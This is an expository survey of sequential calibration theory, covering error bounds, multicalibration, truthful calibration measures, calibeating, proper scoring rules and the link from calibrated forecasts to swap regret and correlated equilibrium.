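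Dagan and colleagues did not calculate $\varepsilon$. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, simplified the labeler's strategy and showed that it leaves at most about $n^{0.0083}\,t^{0.9575}$ signs after $t$ moves on $n$ cells. They also used fewer simulated games to turn the strategy into a forecaster, and obtained the exponent 0.662942288. This is the smallest exponent known for the l1 error, and it is not known whether it can be reduced to the lower bound of 0.54389.

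The improvement matters for the theory because it proves that $T^{2/3}$ is not the true rate, but it has no practical value yet. Even ignoring constants, $T^{0.662942288}$ falls to half of $T^{2/3}$ only after about $10^{81}$ rounds.

The minimax step also gives no usable way to compute the forecasts. Zhang (2026) solved this problem in July, in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. Zhang's forecaster replaces the unknown chance of rain with an estimate and corrects for the resulting errors by a method like Blackwell's. The total running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. Computer scientists call this efficient because it is a fixed power of $T$, up to a logarithm, but a million rounds would take about $10^{22}$ steps, so forecast hedging is still the practical choice.

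### A square-root guarantee without randomising

The kernel method K29\* already keeps the smooth error below $0.82\sqrt T$. Qiao and Zheng's bound on the gap between smooth error and calibration distance gives the calibration distance the same $\sqrt T$ rate. Their own forecaster was the solution of an enormous minimax problem, and they asked for a simple deterministic one. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives one whose analysis takes about a page.

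Their forecaster keeps an imaginary ledger alongside her real record, and uses a variant of Gupta and Ramdas's method to assign each day in the ledger to a multiple of $1/m$. Before each day's outcome, she finds two neighbouring multiples, the lower with a residual total of at least zero in the ledger and the upper with a total of at most zero. She announces either one, then enters the day in the ledger under whichever of the two turns out to be closer to the outcome.

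Suppose the ledger's totals are $+0.5$ at 30% and $-0.2$ at 40%. A rainy day changes the total at 40% to $-0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4$, and a dry day changes the total at 30% to $0.5 - 0.3 = +0.2$. The new residual never has the same sign as the total it is added to, so no total exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the l1 error of the ledger is at most $m+1$.

Her real forecasts differ from those in the ledger by at most $1/m$ per round. Moving every forecast to its ledger value and then repairing the ledger gives

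$$\text{calibration distance} \;\le\; \frac Tm + m + 1 \;=\; 2\sqrt T + 1 \qquad\text{for } m = \sqrt T .$$

After a million rounds, changing the forecaster's predictions by about 0.2 percentage points on average is enough to make them perfectly calibrated. The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

### An adversary who follows the residual

Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster facing fair coin tosses can keep the smooth error below order $\sqrt T$. Suppose she forecasts 50% for the first 500,000 of a million tosses and sees 350 more heads than expected. She can then forecast 50.14% for the next 250,000 tosses, which on average produce 350 fewer heads than those forecasts imply. Because 50% and 50.14% are so close, the excess and the shortfall nearly cancel in the smooth error. Chance may leave a new error of about 250, which she can correct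 in the same way over the next 125,000 tosses. By adjusting her forecasts like this, she can keep the calibration distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$.

Qiao and Zheng therefore let the adversary stop tossing once the error is large and repeat one outcome for the rest of the game. This forces an error of order $T^{1/3}$. Ji and Gu raised it to $\sqrt T$ by making the forecaster's corrections more expensive. Their adversary keeps track of the accumulated residual $S = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)$ and makes it rain with probability

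$$q = \frac12 + \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{3}{4\sqrt T},$$

until $|S|$ reaches $\sqrt T/3$. Then he freezes. If $S$ is positive it rains every day from then on, and if $S$ is negative every day is dry, so $|S|$ can never fall again.

In a game of 10,000 rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.0075 and the adversary freezes when $|S|$ reaches about 33. When $S$ is $+20$, the chance of rain is 65%. If the forecaster always states the true chance, $S$ drifts at random and would typically move by more than 40 over the whole game. To bring $S$ down deliberately, she has to say more than 65%. When $S$ is negative, the chance of rain is below 50%, and she has to say less than the true chance to bring $S$ back up. Her corrections therefore push her forecasts too far from 50%.

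The test function $f(p) = \tfrac12 - p$ detects this pattern. If she says 66% when the chance is 65%, her expected residual is $-0.01$ and its weight is $-0.16$, so their product adds 0.0016 to the weighted sum. With a fair coin, the same one-point correction, saying 51%, adds only 0.0001.

The proof compares $S^2$ with the weighted sum $A = \sum_i (\tfrac12 - p_i)(y_i - p_i)$. Write $d = q - p$ for the gap between the true chance and the forecast. On each round before the freeze, the expected changes are

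$$\begin{aligned}
\text{change in } A &= d^2 - \lambda S d, \\
\text{change in } S^2 &= q(1-q) + d^2 + 2Sd .
\end{aligned}$$

To keep $S^2$ small, the forecaster must make $Sd$ negative, but that raises $A$. In $A + \tfrac\lambda2 S^2$ the two terms containing $Sd$ cancel. Since $q$ stays between $1/4$ and $3/4$, the combined quantity rises on average by at least

$$\frac\lambda2\, q(1-q) \;\ge\; \frac{3\lambda}{32} \;=\; \frac{9}{128\sqrt T}$$

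per round, whatever she does.

Over $T$ rounds without a freeze, this would add up to $9\sqrt T/128$. The combined quantity is at most $A + |S|/2$, which is the weighted sum for the test function $1-p$ if $S$ is positive and $-p$ if it is negative. The smooth error is at least as large. If the adversary does freeze, a constant test function gives at least $\sqrt T/3$. Weighing the two cases by their probabilities, Ji and Gu obtain

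$$\text{expected smooth error} \;\ge\; \frac{9}{155}\sqrt T .$$

The calibration distance is at least half the smooth error, so the same rate holds for it. These bounds have explicit constants. Over a million rounds, the best guarantee is between 58 and 816 for the smooth error and between 29 and 2,001 for the calibration distance.

An adversary who must fix all the outcomes in advance can force just as much calibration error. He simulates the game beforehand against the forecaster's average forecast on each round and uses the simulated outcomes. The largest of the weighted sums in the proof is a convex function of the forecasts, so the forecaster cannot lower its expected value by randomising around those averages.

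### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration means calibration within every listed group of days, such as weekends and days with falling air pressure. Its error is the largest l1 error in any group. Known methods keep this error to about $T^{2/3}$ even when the number of groups grows as a power of $T$.

When there are only a few groups and they depend only on side information, the forecaster can run a separate copy of her method for each combination of groups. For example, she needs four copies if the groups are weekends and days with falling pressure. The error still grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration, although the constant can double with each additional group.

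This approach fails if a day's group depends on the forecast itself, because the forecaster does not know which copy to use until she has made the forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that three such groups are enough to force an error of order $T^{2/3}$, even though the groups do not overlap. Each day, the adversary announces as side information the true chance of rain, which cycles through about $T^{1/3}$ values between 25% and 75%. One group contains the days on which the forecast is above the true chance by at least a margin of about $T^{-1/3}$, another the days on which it is below by at least that much, and the third all the other days.

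If the forecaster is often outside the margin, each such day adds about $T^{-1/3}$ to her error, and forecasts that are too high cannot cancel forecasts that are too low because they belong to different groups. If she stays inside it, she has to use about $T^{1/3}$ separate forecast values, each with an error of about $T^{1/3}$ from chance. Either way, the total error is of order $T^{2/3}$. Ordinary l1 error can grow more slowly than that, so multicalibration is strictly harder. Collina and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for groups that depend only on side information, but there the adversary needs a number of groups that grows like $(\log T)^3$.

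### Many outcomes or many events

When there are $d$ possible outcomes instead of two, the older methods choose forecasts from a grid whose size grows exponentially with $d$. They need $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ rounds, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to bring the average error down to $\varepsilon$.

Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, gave the first method that reaches any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$ in a number of days polynomial in $d$. Each day the forecaster picks one of about $(\ln d)/\varepsilon^2$ simpler methods at random. Each of these divides the game into windows of its own length and predicts the frequencies observed so far in the current window.

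Each of these methods does badly only if the frequencies change a lot within its windows. The weather is then more predictable within parts of a window than over the whole window, which means that its average entropy falls as the windows get shorter. Entropy starts at no more than $\ln d$ and cannot become negative, so it cannot fall substantially at every window length. Most of the methods must therefore do well, and so does a random choice among them.

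Peng's method needs about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ rounds, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced this to about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ in October 2026. With 50 outcomes and an average error of 0.1, and with every constant in the exponents set to 1, the three formulas give:

| Method | Rounds needed |
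|---|---|
| Grid | $10^{50}$ |
| Peng | $10^{170}$ |
| Fishelson and Mohri | $10^{17}$ |

For these values, Peng's formula is worse than the grid's. It is better only when there are many more outcomes or the target accuracy is lower. Even $10^{17}$ rounds is far more than any forecaster will see.

Each day, Fishelson and Mohri's forecaster averages past outcomes with weights $1, \tfrac13, \tfrac15, \dots$, starting from the most recent, and stores the result. She then picks one of the stored averages at random as her forecast, with probabilities proportional to the same weights. For example, if the only possible outcomes are rain and no rain, then after one dry day and two rainy ones the stored averages for rain are 0%, 75% and 87%. She forecasts 87% with probability 0.65, 75% with probability 0.22 and 0% with probability 0.13.

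The same rule works for many events at once, such as rain in each of $d$ cities, if the error on each group of equal forecasts is measured as the largest error for any city. Earlier methods needed a number of rounds exponential in $d$ here too.

Peng also proved that, with $d$ outcomes, every method needs at least about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds to reach a calibration error of $\varepsilon$. A fixed power of $d$ is therefore enough only if $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. For an error of $1/d$, for example, the number of rounds must grow faster than any power of $d$.

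### Outcomes that stay near one level

Calibration error can shrink faster when no adversary chooses the weather, which is the usual case. Suppose the chance of rain is the same every day. The forecaster can divide time into periods, each twice as long as the last, and forecast the frequency of rain from earlier periods. Her l1 error is then only of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, but the same rule fails against an adversary. In *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) give forecasting algorithms that do well in both situations and need no advance knowledge of which one applies.

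Let $q_t$ be the true chance of rain on day $t$, and let $C$ be the sum of its distances from the median chance over the whole game. Let $W$ be the number of stretches within which the chance is constant. Up to logarithmic factors, the l1 error is at most the smaller of

$$\sqrt T + (TC)^{1/3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{WT} .$$

If the chance differs from its median by at most one percentage point on average over a million days, $C$ is at most 10,000 and the first formula gives about 3,200. If the million days instead divide into four stretches, each with its own constant chance, the second formula gives 2,000. The rate $T^{2/3}$ would give 10,000.

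Liu and colleagues replace the usual $T^{1/3}$ rate for $T$ times the calibration score with the smaller of $(1+C)^{1/3}$ and $W$. Their forecaster achieves this by spacing her possible forecasts more closely near the frequencies she has already observed, because she will need them most there if the weather is stable.

$C$ measures how far the chance of rain strays from its median, not how quickly it changes. If the chance rises steadily from 20% to 80% over a million days, it barely changes from day to day, but its average distance from the median is 15 percentage points. The first formula then gives about 6,300, so a slowly changing chance helps the forecaster much less than one that stays near a single level.

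## Calibration and proper scoring rules

Calibration error measures only part of the quality of forecasts. A proper scoring rule also measures how well they separate, for example, wet days from dry ones. Calibration error sometimes gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe, but a proper scoring rule never does.

### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule sets a penalty $L(p,y)$ for the forecast $p$ when the outcome is $y$. If the chance of rain is $q$, the expected penalty under the Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The Brier score is proper because this penalty is lowest at $p = q$.

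Other natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the distance $|y-p|$ and the chance of rain is 30%, the expected penalty is $0.3 + 0.4p$. The forecaster minimizes this by saying 0% instead of 30%. The logarithmic score, which is $-\ln p$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, is proper but has no upper limit. Someone who says 0% and sees rain receives an infinite penalty.

### Calibration plus refinement

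The same calculation works with observed frequencies in place of probabilities. Take all the rounds with forecast $p$, and let $\bar y(p)$ be the fraction of them with outcome 1. Their average Brier penalty is $(p-\bar y(p))^2 + \bar y(p)(1-\bar y(p))$. Averaging over all rounds gives

$$\text{Brier score} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(p_t-\bar y(p_t)\big)^2}_{\text{calibration score}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t}\bar y(p_t)\big(1-\bar y(p_t)\big)}_{\text{refinement score}} .$$

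The meteorologists Frederick Sanders and Allan Murphy developed this decomposition in 1963 and 1972. For the record of twenty days forecast at 30% or 70%, the Brier score of 0.25 splits into a calibration score of 0.01 and a refinement score of 0.24.

The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within groups of equal forecasts. It depends on how the forecaster sorts the days into groups, but not on the number she attaches to each group. Foster and Hart illustrate this with weather that alternates between rain and no rain:

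| Forecasts on wet and dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the first can tell wet days from dry ones. The third sorts the days as well as the first but gives the wrong probabilities. Her Brier score is still much better than that of the second, who always says 50%.

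Splitting a group of days into smaller groups never raises the refinement score. If the forecast is different every day, the score is zero even for a forecaster who knows nothing. A low refinement score is therefore evidence of skill only if the forecaster uses few different values compared with the number of days.

### Scores as mixtures of decisions

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that every proper score for two outcomes combines the losses from many simple decisions. Suppose your loss is $\theta$ if you carry an umbrella on a dry day and $1-\theta$ if you get caught in the rain without one. Carrying it minimizes your expected loss if the chance of rain is above $\theta$. In Höltgen's umbrella example, the losses were one and three, so the threshold $\theta$ was 25%.

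We can charge the forecaster whatever it costs you to act on her forecast. That is a proper score, because the true probability always leads to the cheapest decision on average. Now add up these charges over people with different thresholds, giving weight $w(\theta)$ to threshold $\theta$. If it rains, the people with thresholds above $p$ get wet. If it is dry, the people with thresholds below $p$ have carried an umbrella for nothing. The total penalties are

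$$L(p,1) = \int_p^1 (1-\theta)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad L(p,0) = \int_0^p \theta\,w(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Schervish's theorem states that, under mild conditions, every proper score has this form for some choice of weights, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. The constant weight $w = 2$ gives the Brier score, which is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. The weight $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ gives the logarithmic score. If all the weight is on one threshold, the score counts only one kind of decision.

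This explains why proper scores can disagree about miscalibration. If the forecast is $p$ and the frequency of rain is $q$, only people with a threshold $\theta$ between $p$ and $q$ make the wrong decision, and they lose $|\theta-q|$ per day on average. The calibration part of the score is therefore the integral of $|\theta-q|\,w(\theta)$ between $p$ and $q$. For the Brier score this is $(p-q)^2$, which depends only on the gap between $p$ and $q$. The penalty is 0.0016 per day both for a forecaster who says 50% when the frequency is 54% and for one who says 1% when the frequency is 5%. Under the logarithmic score the penalties are about 0.003 and 0.041, because it gives much more weight to people with thresholds near 0% or 100%. Which error is worse depends on the thresholds of the people who use the forecasts.

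### How dishonest forecasts can lower calibration error

A proper score is computed for each forecast separately, but calibration error sums residuals over groups of days, so a forecaster can use one day's forecast to offset an unlucky residual from an earlier day. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the weather comes in blocks of three days. It rains with probability one half on the first day, never on the second and always on the third.

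An honest forecaster who knows this says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 10,000 blocks, the number of wet days among those she forecast at 50% differs from 5,000 by about 40 on average, so her l1 error and smooth error are both about 40. A dishonest forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If it rains, she says 50% again on the second day, which she knows will be dry. If it doesn't, she says 50% again on the third day, which she knows will be wet. On the remaining day she tells the truth. Every block contributes one wet and one dry day at 50%, so her calibration error is zero. Her average Brier score is $1/6$, twice the honest forecaster's $1/12$.

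A forecaster can lower her calibration error by misreporting her beliefs, even without knowing future outcomes. If she honestly says 50% for every one of $T$ fair coin tosses, her smooth calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$. The forecaster in Qiao and Zheng's result keeps it to a power of $\log T$ by shading her forecasts slightly to offset past residuals. Saying 50.14% instead of 50% for 250,000 tosses adds only about 0.5 to the expected total Brier penalty of 62,500 that she would incur by being honest. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that the same gap between honest and shaded forecasts exists whenever the outcomes are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

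The l1 error can penalize honest forecasts even more. If the true chance of rain is close to 50% but slightly different every day, honest forecasts have an l1 error of about $T/2$ over $T$ days, and rounding them all to 50% reduces it to order $\sqrt T$.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues asked whether a measure of calibration could avoid this problem. They call a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest possible expected penalty, and approximately truthful if the expected penalty for doing so is within a constant factor of the lowest. A measure that is always zero is truthful, so they add two conditions for outcomes that behave like tosses of one coin. A measure is complete if the total penalty for always stating the coin's true bias grows more slowly than $T$. It is sound if the total penalty for always stating any other fixed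 probability grows in proportion to $T$.

| Measure (total over $T$ rounds) | Complete | Sound | Largest known gap between honest and best forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 error | yes | yes | order $T$ against 0 |
| Smooth error, calibration distance | yes | yes | order $\sqrt T$ against 0 |
| Brier score | no | yes | none |
| Subsampled smooth error | yes | yes | a constant factor |

The Brier score is not complete because even the correct forecast for a fair coin has a total penalty of $T/4$ over $T$ days. "Truthfulness of Calibration Measures" introduces the last measure, which is the smooth calibration error averaged over all subsets of the days.

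In the three-day example, subsampling removes the dishonest forecaster's advantage. Each of the dishonest forecaster's blocks contains a residual of $+\tfrac12$ and one of $-\tfrac12$. The sample includes only the first with probability one quarter and only the second with probability one quarter; otherwise the block contributes zero. The honest forecaster's single residual at 50% has the same distribution after sampling, so both forecasters have an expected penalty of about 28 after 10,000 blocks. In general, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and a deterministic forecaster can keep the subsampled error to order $\sqrt T$ against any adversary.

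People who act when a forecast crosses a threshold may prefer a different test, the step calibration error in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025). For each threshold, it sums the residuals of all forecasts up to that threshold. The error is the largest of these sums in absolute value.

Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster must announce all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) achieves it by averaging an error over ways of dividing the forecasts into two bins. The argument relies on the fact that variances of independent outcomes add up. The expected square of a bin's total residual is the sum of the variances of its outcomes plus the square of its expected residual. The sum of the variances over all the bins is the same however the forecaster sorts the days, and honest forecasts make every expected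 residual zero. The argument fails if she sees outcomes between forecasts, because she can then put a later day in the same bin as an earlier mistake.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful when forecasters receive feedback. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each of the first $n$ days is wet or dry, and the next $n$ days are certain to be wet. With probability $2^{-n}$, the first $n$ days are all dry. An honest forecaster then has $n$ dry days at 50% and $n$ wet days at 100%, which looks badly miscalibrated. If she instead keeps saying 50%, half of her 50% days are wet and her record is perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores the order of the days and distinguishes calibrated from miscalibrated records must give the second record a lower penalty when $n$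 is large. She can therefore lower her expected penalty by lying only in this rare case. The paper extends the argument to measures that depend on the order.

Because the opportunity to gain is so rare, a measure can come extremely close to truthfulness. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for luck from the average smooth error, replace negative results by zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score:

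$$\max\!\Big(\frac{\text{smooth error}}{T} - T^{-\alpha},\; 0\Big) \;+\; T^{-\alpha}\times\text{Brier score}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < \tfrac12 .$$

Chance almost never pushes an honest forecaster's calibration error above the allowance, so lying can barely reduce the first term, and the Brier term penalises it. For large $T$, honesty is optimal up to a factor of $1 + \exp(-T^{1-2\alpha}/64)$. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and a million rounds, this factor is about 1.0000002. However, the measure is poor at detecting small errors. With the same values, the allowance is 0.032, so the first term does not penalise a forecaster who is two percentage points too high every day, and the Brier term raises her penalty by only about 0.00001.

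### Beating a forecaster by her own calibration score

Once the record is complete, we can improve a forecaster's Brier score by replacing each of her forecasts with the frequency of rain on the days when she used it. If it rained on 40% of the days when she forecast 70%, we change those forecasts to 40%. This reduces the calibration score to zero and leaves the refinement score unchanged, so the Brier score falls by the original calibration score. Foster and Hart call such an improvement calibeating, and they showed how to achieve it day by day, without knowing the final frequencies.

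Their rule is to wait for the other forecaster's announcement and then forecast the average outcome on the earlier days when she announced the same value. On the first day with a new value, any forecast will do. If she says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones, the rule gives 100% and 0% after the first day with each value. If the forecast on each of those two first days is 50%, the total squared error is 0.5. Over 100 days that averages 0.005 per day, compared with her 0.0625.

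To see what the rule costs in general, consider one group of days with the same announcement. Suppose the group has $i-1$ days so far, with average outcome $a$, and a new outcome $y$ arrives. The sum of squared distances from the group's average then rises by

$$\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(y-a)^2 .$$

The rule forecast $a$, so its penalty was $(y-a)^2$. That exceeds the rise by $(y-a)^2/i$, which is at most $1/i$. Over $n$ days these excesses add up to at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n \le 1+\ln n$. If the other forecaster uses $m$ different values, then

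$$\text{new Brier score} \;\le\; \text{old Brier score} - \text{old calibration score} + \frac{m(1+\ln T)}{T} .$$

This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an adversary chooses both. With ten values and 10,000 days, the last term is about 0.010. After $r$ wet days out of $n$ in a group, forecasting $(r+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ instead of $r/n$ cuts this term to a quarter, or about 0.0026. Foster and Hart proved that no method can guarantee a smaller leading term. An improvement over 10,000 days is therefore certain only if the root-mean-square difference between the original forecasts and their observed frequencies is more than about five percentage points, and guaranteeing an improvement when the difference is smaller requires a longer record.

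The rule also needs groups of reasonable size. Suppose the other forecaster uses each value for only two days, the first dry and the second wet. Her refinement score is 0.25, but the running average is 0% on the second day of each group, when it rains, so the new Brier score is at least 0.5.

### Calibeating and being calibrated

The new forecasts may also be miscalibrated, for example when the running averages never repeat and each new forecast forms its own group. A third forecaster could then calibeat the second, a fourth the third, and so on, but the losses from each step would accumulate.

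A forecaster who could calibeat herself would end this chain, since the excess of her Brier score over her own refinement score is just her calibration score. She would have to announce a value that equals the average outcome on the earlier days when she announced it. Such a value need not exist, but she can randomise between neighbouring values, as in forecast hedging. To calibeat another forecaster as well, she runs a separate copy of the hedging method for each value the other announces. If she chooses from $k$ values, with every probability within $\delta$ of one of them, then her expected calibration score and her expected excess over the other's refinement score are each at most

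$$\delta^2 + \frac{mk(1+\ln T)}{T} .$$

With ten values for each forecaster and a million rounds, this is about 0.004.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Calibeating Made Simple* that calibeating is equivalent to keeping regret low. The refinement score is what the best fixed forecast for each group would have scored in hindsight, so running a separate low-regret method on each group calibeats. The lowest achievable regret also determines the smallest achievable excess over the refinement score. The total excess is of order $m\log T$ for the Brier and logarithmic scores, and of order $\sqrt{mT}$ for bounded proper scores in general.

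For two outcomes, they also obtained a new combination of guarantees, in which the total excess loss in calibeating is of order $m\log T$ and $T$ times the calibration score grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Their method weights a calibeating method and a calibrated one so that its total loss exceeds the first's by at most a bounded amount and the second's by about $\sqrt T$. Foster and Hart's method, with the best choice of grid, has order $m^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ for both quantities. For ten values and a million rounds, ignoring constants and hidden logarithms, the new method gives about 140 for calibeating and 1,000 for calibration, while Foster and Hart's gives about 460 for each. Nobody knows whether a forecaster can keep the calibeating term logarithmic in $T$ while $T$ times the calibration score grows only like $T^{1/3}$.

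### Several forecasters at once

One can calibeat several forecasters by grouping days by the combination of their announcements and forecasting the running average of the outcomes within each group. Foster and Hart show that this method beats each forecaster by that forecaster's calibration score, up to the error from learning the averages. It can do much better than the best forecaster. Suppose two forecasters each say 40% or 60%, all four combinations occur equally often, and it rains exactly when the two disagree. It rains on half the days in each forecaster's groups, so each forecaster has a refinement score of 0.25, while grouping by both announcements gives a refinement score of 0 because together they determine the weather.

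This is difficult because ten forecasters with ten values each can produce $10^{10}$ combinations, most of which would never occur twice. Foster and Hart also gave more complicated methods whose total excess loss is of order $(N+m)\log T$ for $N$ forecasters with $m$ values each over $T$ rounds. Chen and colleagues reduced this to $\log N + m\log T$ and proved that this is the best possible order for the Brier and logarithmic scores. They calibeat each forecaster separately, then combine the results with a standard method that gives more weight to whichever has done best so far. For ten forecasters with ten values and a million rounds, the formula gives about 140 in total, or 0.00014 per round. But this method is designed only to match the best individual refinement score, and would not detect patterns across forecasters, such as rain when two of them disagree.

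### All bounded scores at once

The Brier score is only one way of weighting decisions, but *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that calibration guarantees don't depend on it. The reason is that when events occur with frequency $q$, forecasting $p$ instead of $q$ raises the average loss by at most $W|p-q|$, where $W$ is the total of Schervish's weights over all thresholds. The calibration part of any proper score is therefore at most $W$ times the average l1 error, and that error is at most the square root of the ordinary calibration score. $W$ is finite exactly when the score is bounded, so a forecaster who is calibrated in the ordinary sense is calibrated for every bounded proper score. This argument doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

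Calibeating is different, because two proper scores can rank the same groupings in opposite orders. Here are two perfectly calibrated forecasters over the same ten days, five of them wet:

| Forecasts | Brier score | Wrong umbrella decisions at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on five days (one wet), 80% on five days (four wet) | 0.16 | 2 |
| 0% on two dry days, 100% on two wet days, 50% on six days (three wet) | 0.15 | 3 |

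The second forecaster calibeats the first under the Brier score, but her forecasts are worse for people whose threshold for carrying an umbrella is 50%. Someone with a 10% threshold would prefer her forecasts, because on two dry days she forecasts 0% and they can leave the umbrella at home.

The running-average rule still calibeats, with logarithmic regret, under every proper score whose penalties change gradually with the forecast, meaning that its weight function in Schervish's representation is bounded. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm that achieves logarithmic regret for all these scores and the logarithmic score at the same time.

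The rule can fail completely if all the weight is on a single threshold. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry day, and the other forecaster always gives the same forecast. The running average, which starts at 50%, is exactly 50% before every dry day and below 50% before every wet one. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% therefore carries it on every dry day and never on a wet one. Any fixed forecast would have led to the right decision half the time. The Brier score does not reveal the problem, because the forecasts are soon all close to 50%.

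Foster and Hart avoid this failure with the randomised method that hedges separately for each of the other forecaster's values. Within each combination of old and new forecast, the frequency of rain is close to the new forecast. Someone who acts on the new forecast therefore gains almost nothing from also knowing the old one, whatever their threshold. The guarantee is weaker than for the Brier score, because the error enters through its square root. With ten values for each forecaster and a million rounds, the Brier score bound of 0.004 becomes about 0.06 for a score with total weight 1.

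If an oblivious adversary fixes the outcomes in advance, Chen and colleagues get a better rate by adding random noise when choosing the forecast within each group. The expected total excess loss is then of order $\sqrt{mT}$ for all bounded proper scores simultaneously. If the constant is 1, this is about 0.003 per round in the same example.

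## From calibrated forecasts to low-regret decisions

If forecasts are calibrated, people can act on them as if they were true probabilities. They would not have done much better by responding to the same forecasts in any other way.

### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Suppose that carrying an umbrella gives you a loss of 0.35 and getting wet gives you a loss of 1. If the chance of rain is $p$, leaving the umbrella at home gives you an average loss of $p$, so your best response to a forecast above 35% is to carry it.

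On ten days the forecast is 30%, and it rains on four of them. You leave the umbrella at home and your total loss is 4. Carrying it every day would have reduced the loss to 3.5, so your regret is 0.5. The forecasts implied three rainy days, so the group's calibration error is 1. Your regret is smaller than the error because carrying the umbrella reduces your loss only when it rains on more than 35% of the days.

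Calibration error limits regret in every decision. Let $\ell(a,y)$ be the loss from action $a$, and let $\Delta_a = \ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)$ be the extra loss from that action if it rains. The actual loss equals the loss expected at forecast $p$ plus $\Delta_a(y-p)$. If $a$ is the best response to $p$, its expected loss is no higher than that of any other action $b$, so

$$\ell(a,y)-\ell(b,y) \;\le\; (\Delta_a-\Delta_b)(y-p).$$

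Now add up all the days with forecast $p$. If you always respond to the same forecast in the same way, $a$ is fixed within this group, and your regret there is at most $|\Delta_a-\Delta_b|$ times the absolute sum of the residuals. Let $D$ be the largest difference between two values of $\Delta$. Adding up the groups gives

$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; D \times \text{l1 calibration error}.$$

In the umbrella example, $D$ is 1, and for any losses between 0 and 1, $D$ is at most 2. The bound also covers rules that choose a new action for each forecast value, such as "carry the umbrella at 30% but not at 20%".

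Conversely, any miscalibration harms somebody. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days with a 30% forecast. Someone who finds carrying an umbrella 35% as bad as getting wet should carry one on those days, but will leave it at home if they trust the forecast. A record is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts it has swap regret. Foster and Hart prove the corresponding result for long-run calibration and all bounded decisions.

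*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines a measure of error, the calibration decision loss, as the largest swap regret in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. A forecaster can keep its total over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is impossible for the l1 error.

Calibration error and regret can differ because a forecast causes wrong decisions only for people whose threshold lies between the forecast and the observed frequency. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced values equally often over a million days, and each value is half a percentage point below the observed frequency. The l1 calibration error is 5,000. But for any one umbrella price, at most one of the values leads to the wrong decision, so the total regret is at most 50.

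Swap regret is harder to control when the adversary can choose a separate loss for every action, because the unavoidable regret then grows with the number of actions. In a forecasting problem, the adversary can choose only the outcome. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) studies a case in between, where each action is a number from 0 to 1 and the adversary chooses a new convex loss function with limited slope in each of $T$ rounds. It lowers the guaranteed swap regret from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt T$. The same method also gives calibrated medians at that rate, meaning that the outcome exceeds each announced median about half the time.

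### Players who forecast each other

Calibrated forecasts also lead to correlated equilibrium in games. In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire draws a move for each player from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own move. Neither player can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. A traffic light works this way when it signals one driver to go and the other to stop. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' moves are independent.

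In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) consider two players who play a game repeatedly. Each forecasts the other's next move and plays a best response to that forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the joint frequencies of their moves approach the set of correlated equilibria, even without a mediator to coordinate them.

To see why, take all the rounds in which the first player made move $x$. On each of them, $x$ was a best response to her forecast. It is also a best response to the average of those forecasts, because expected losses are linear in the forecast. Calibration makes this average match the frequencies of her opponent's moves on the same rounds. She therefore could not have gained by replacing $x$ with another move, and the same reasoning applies to her opponent.

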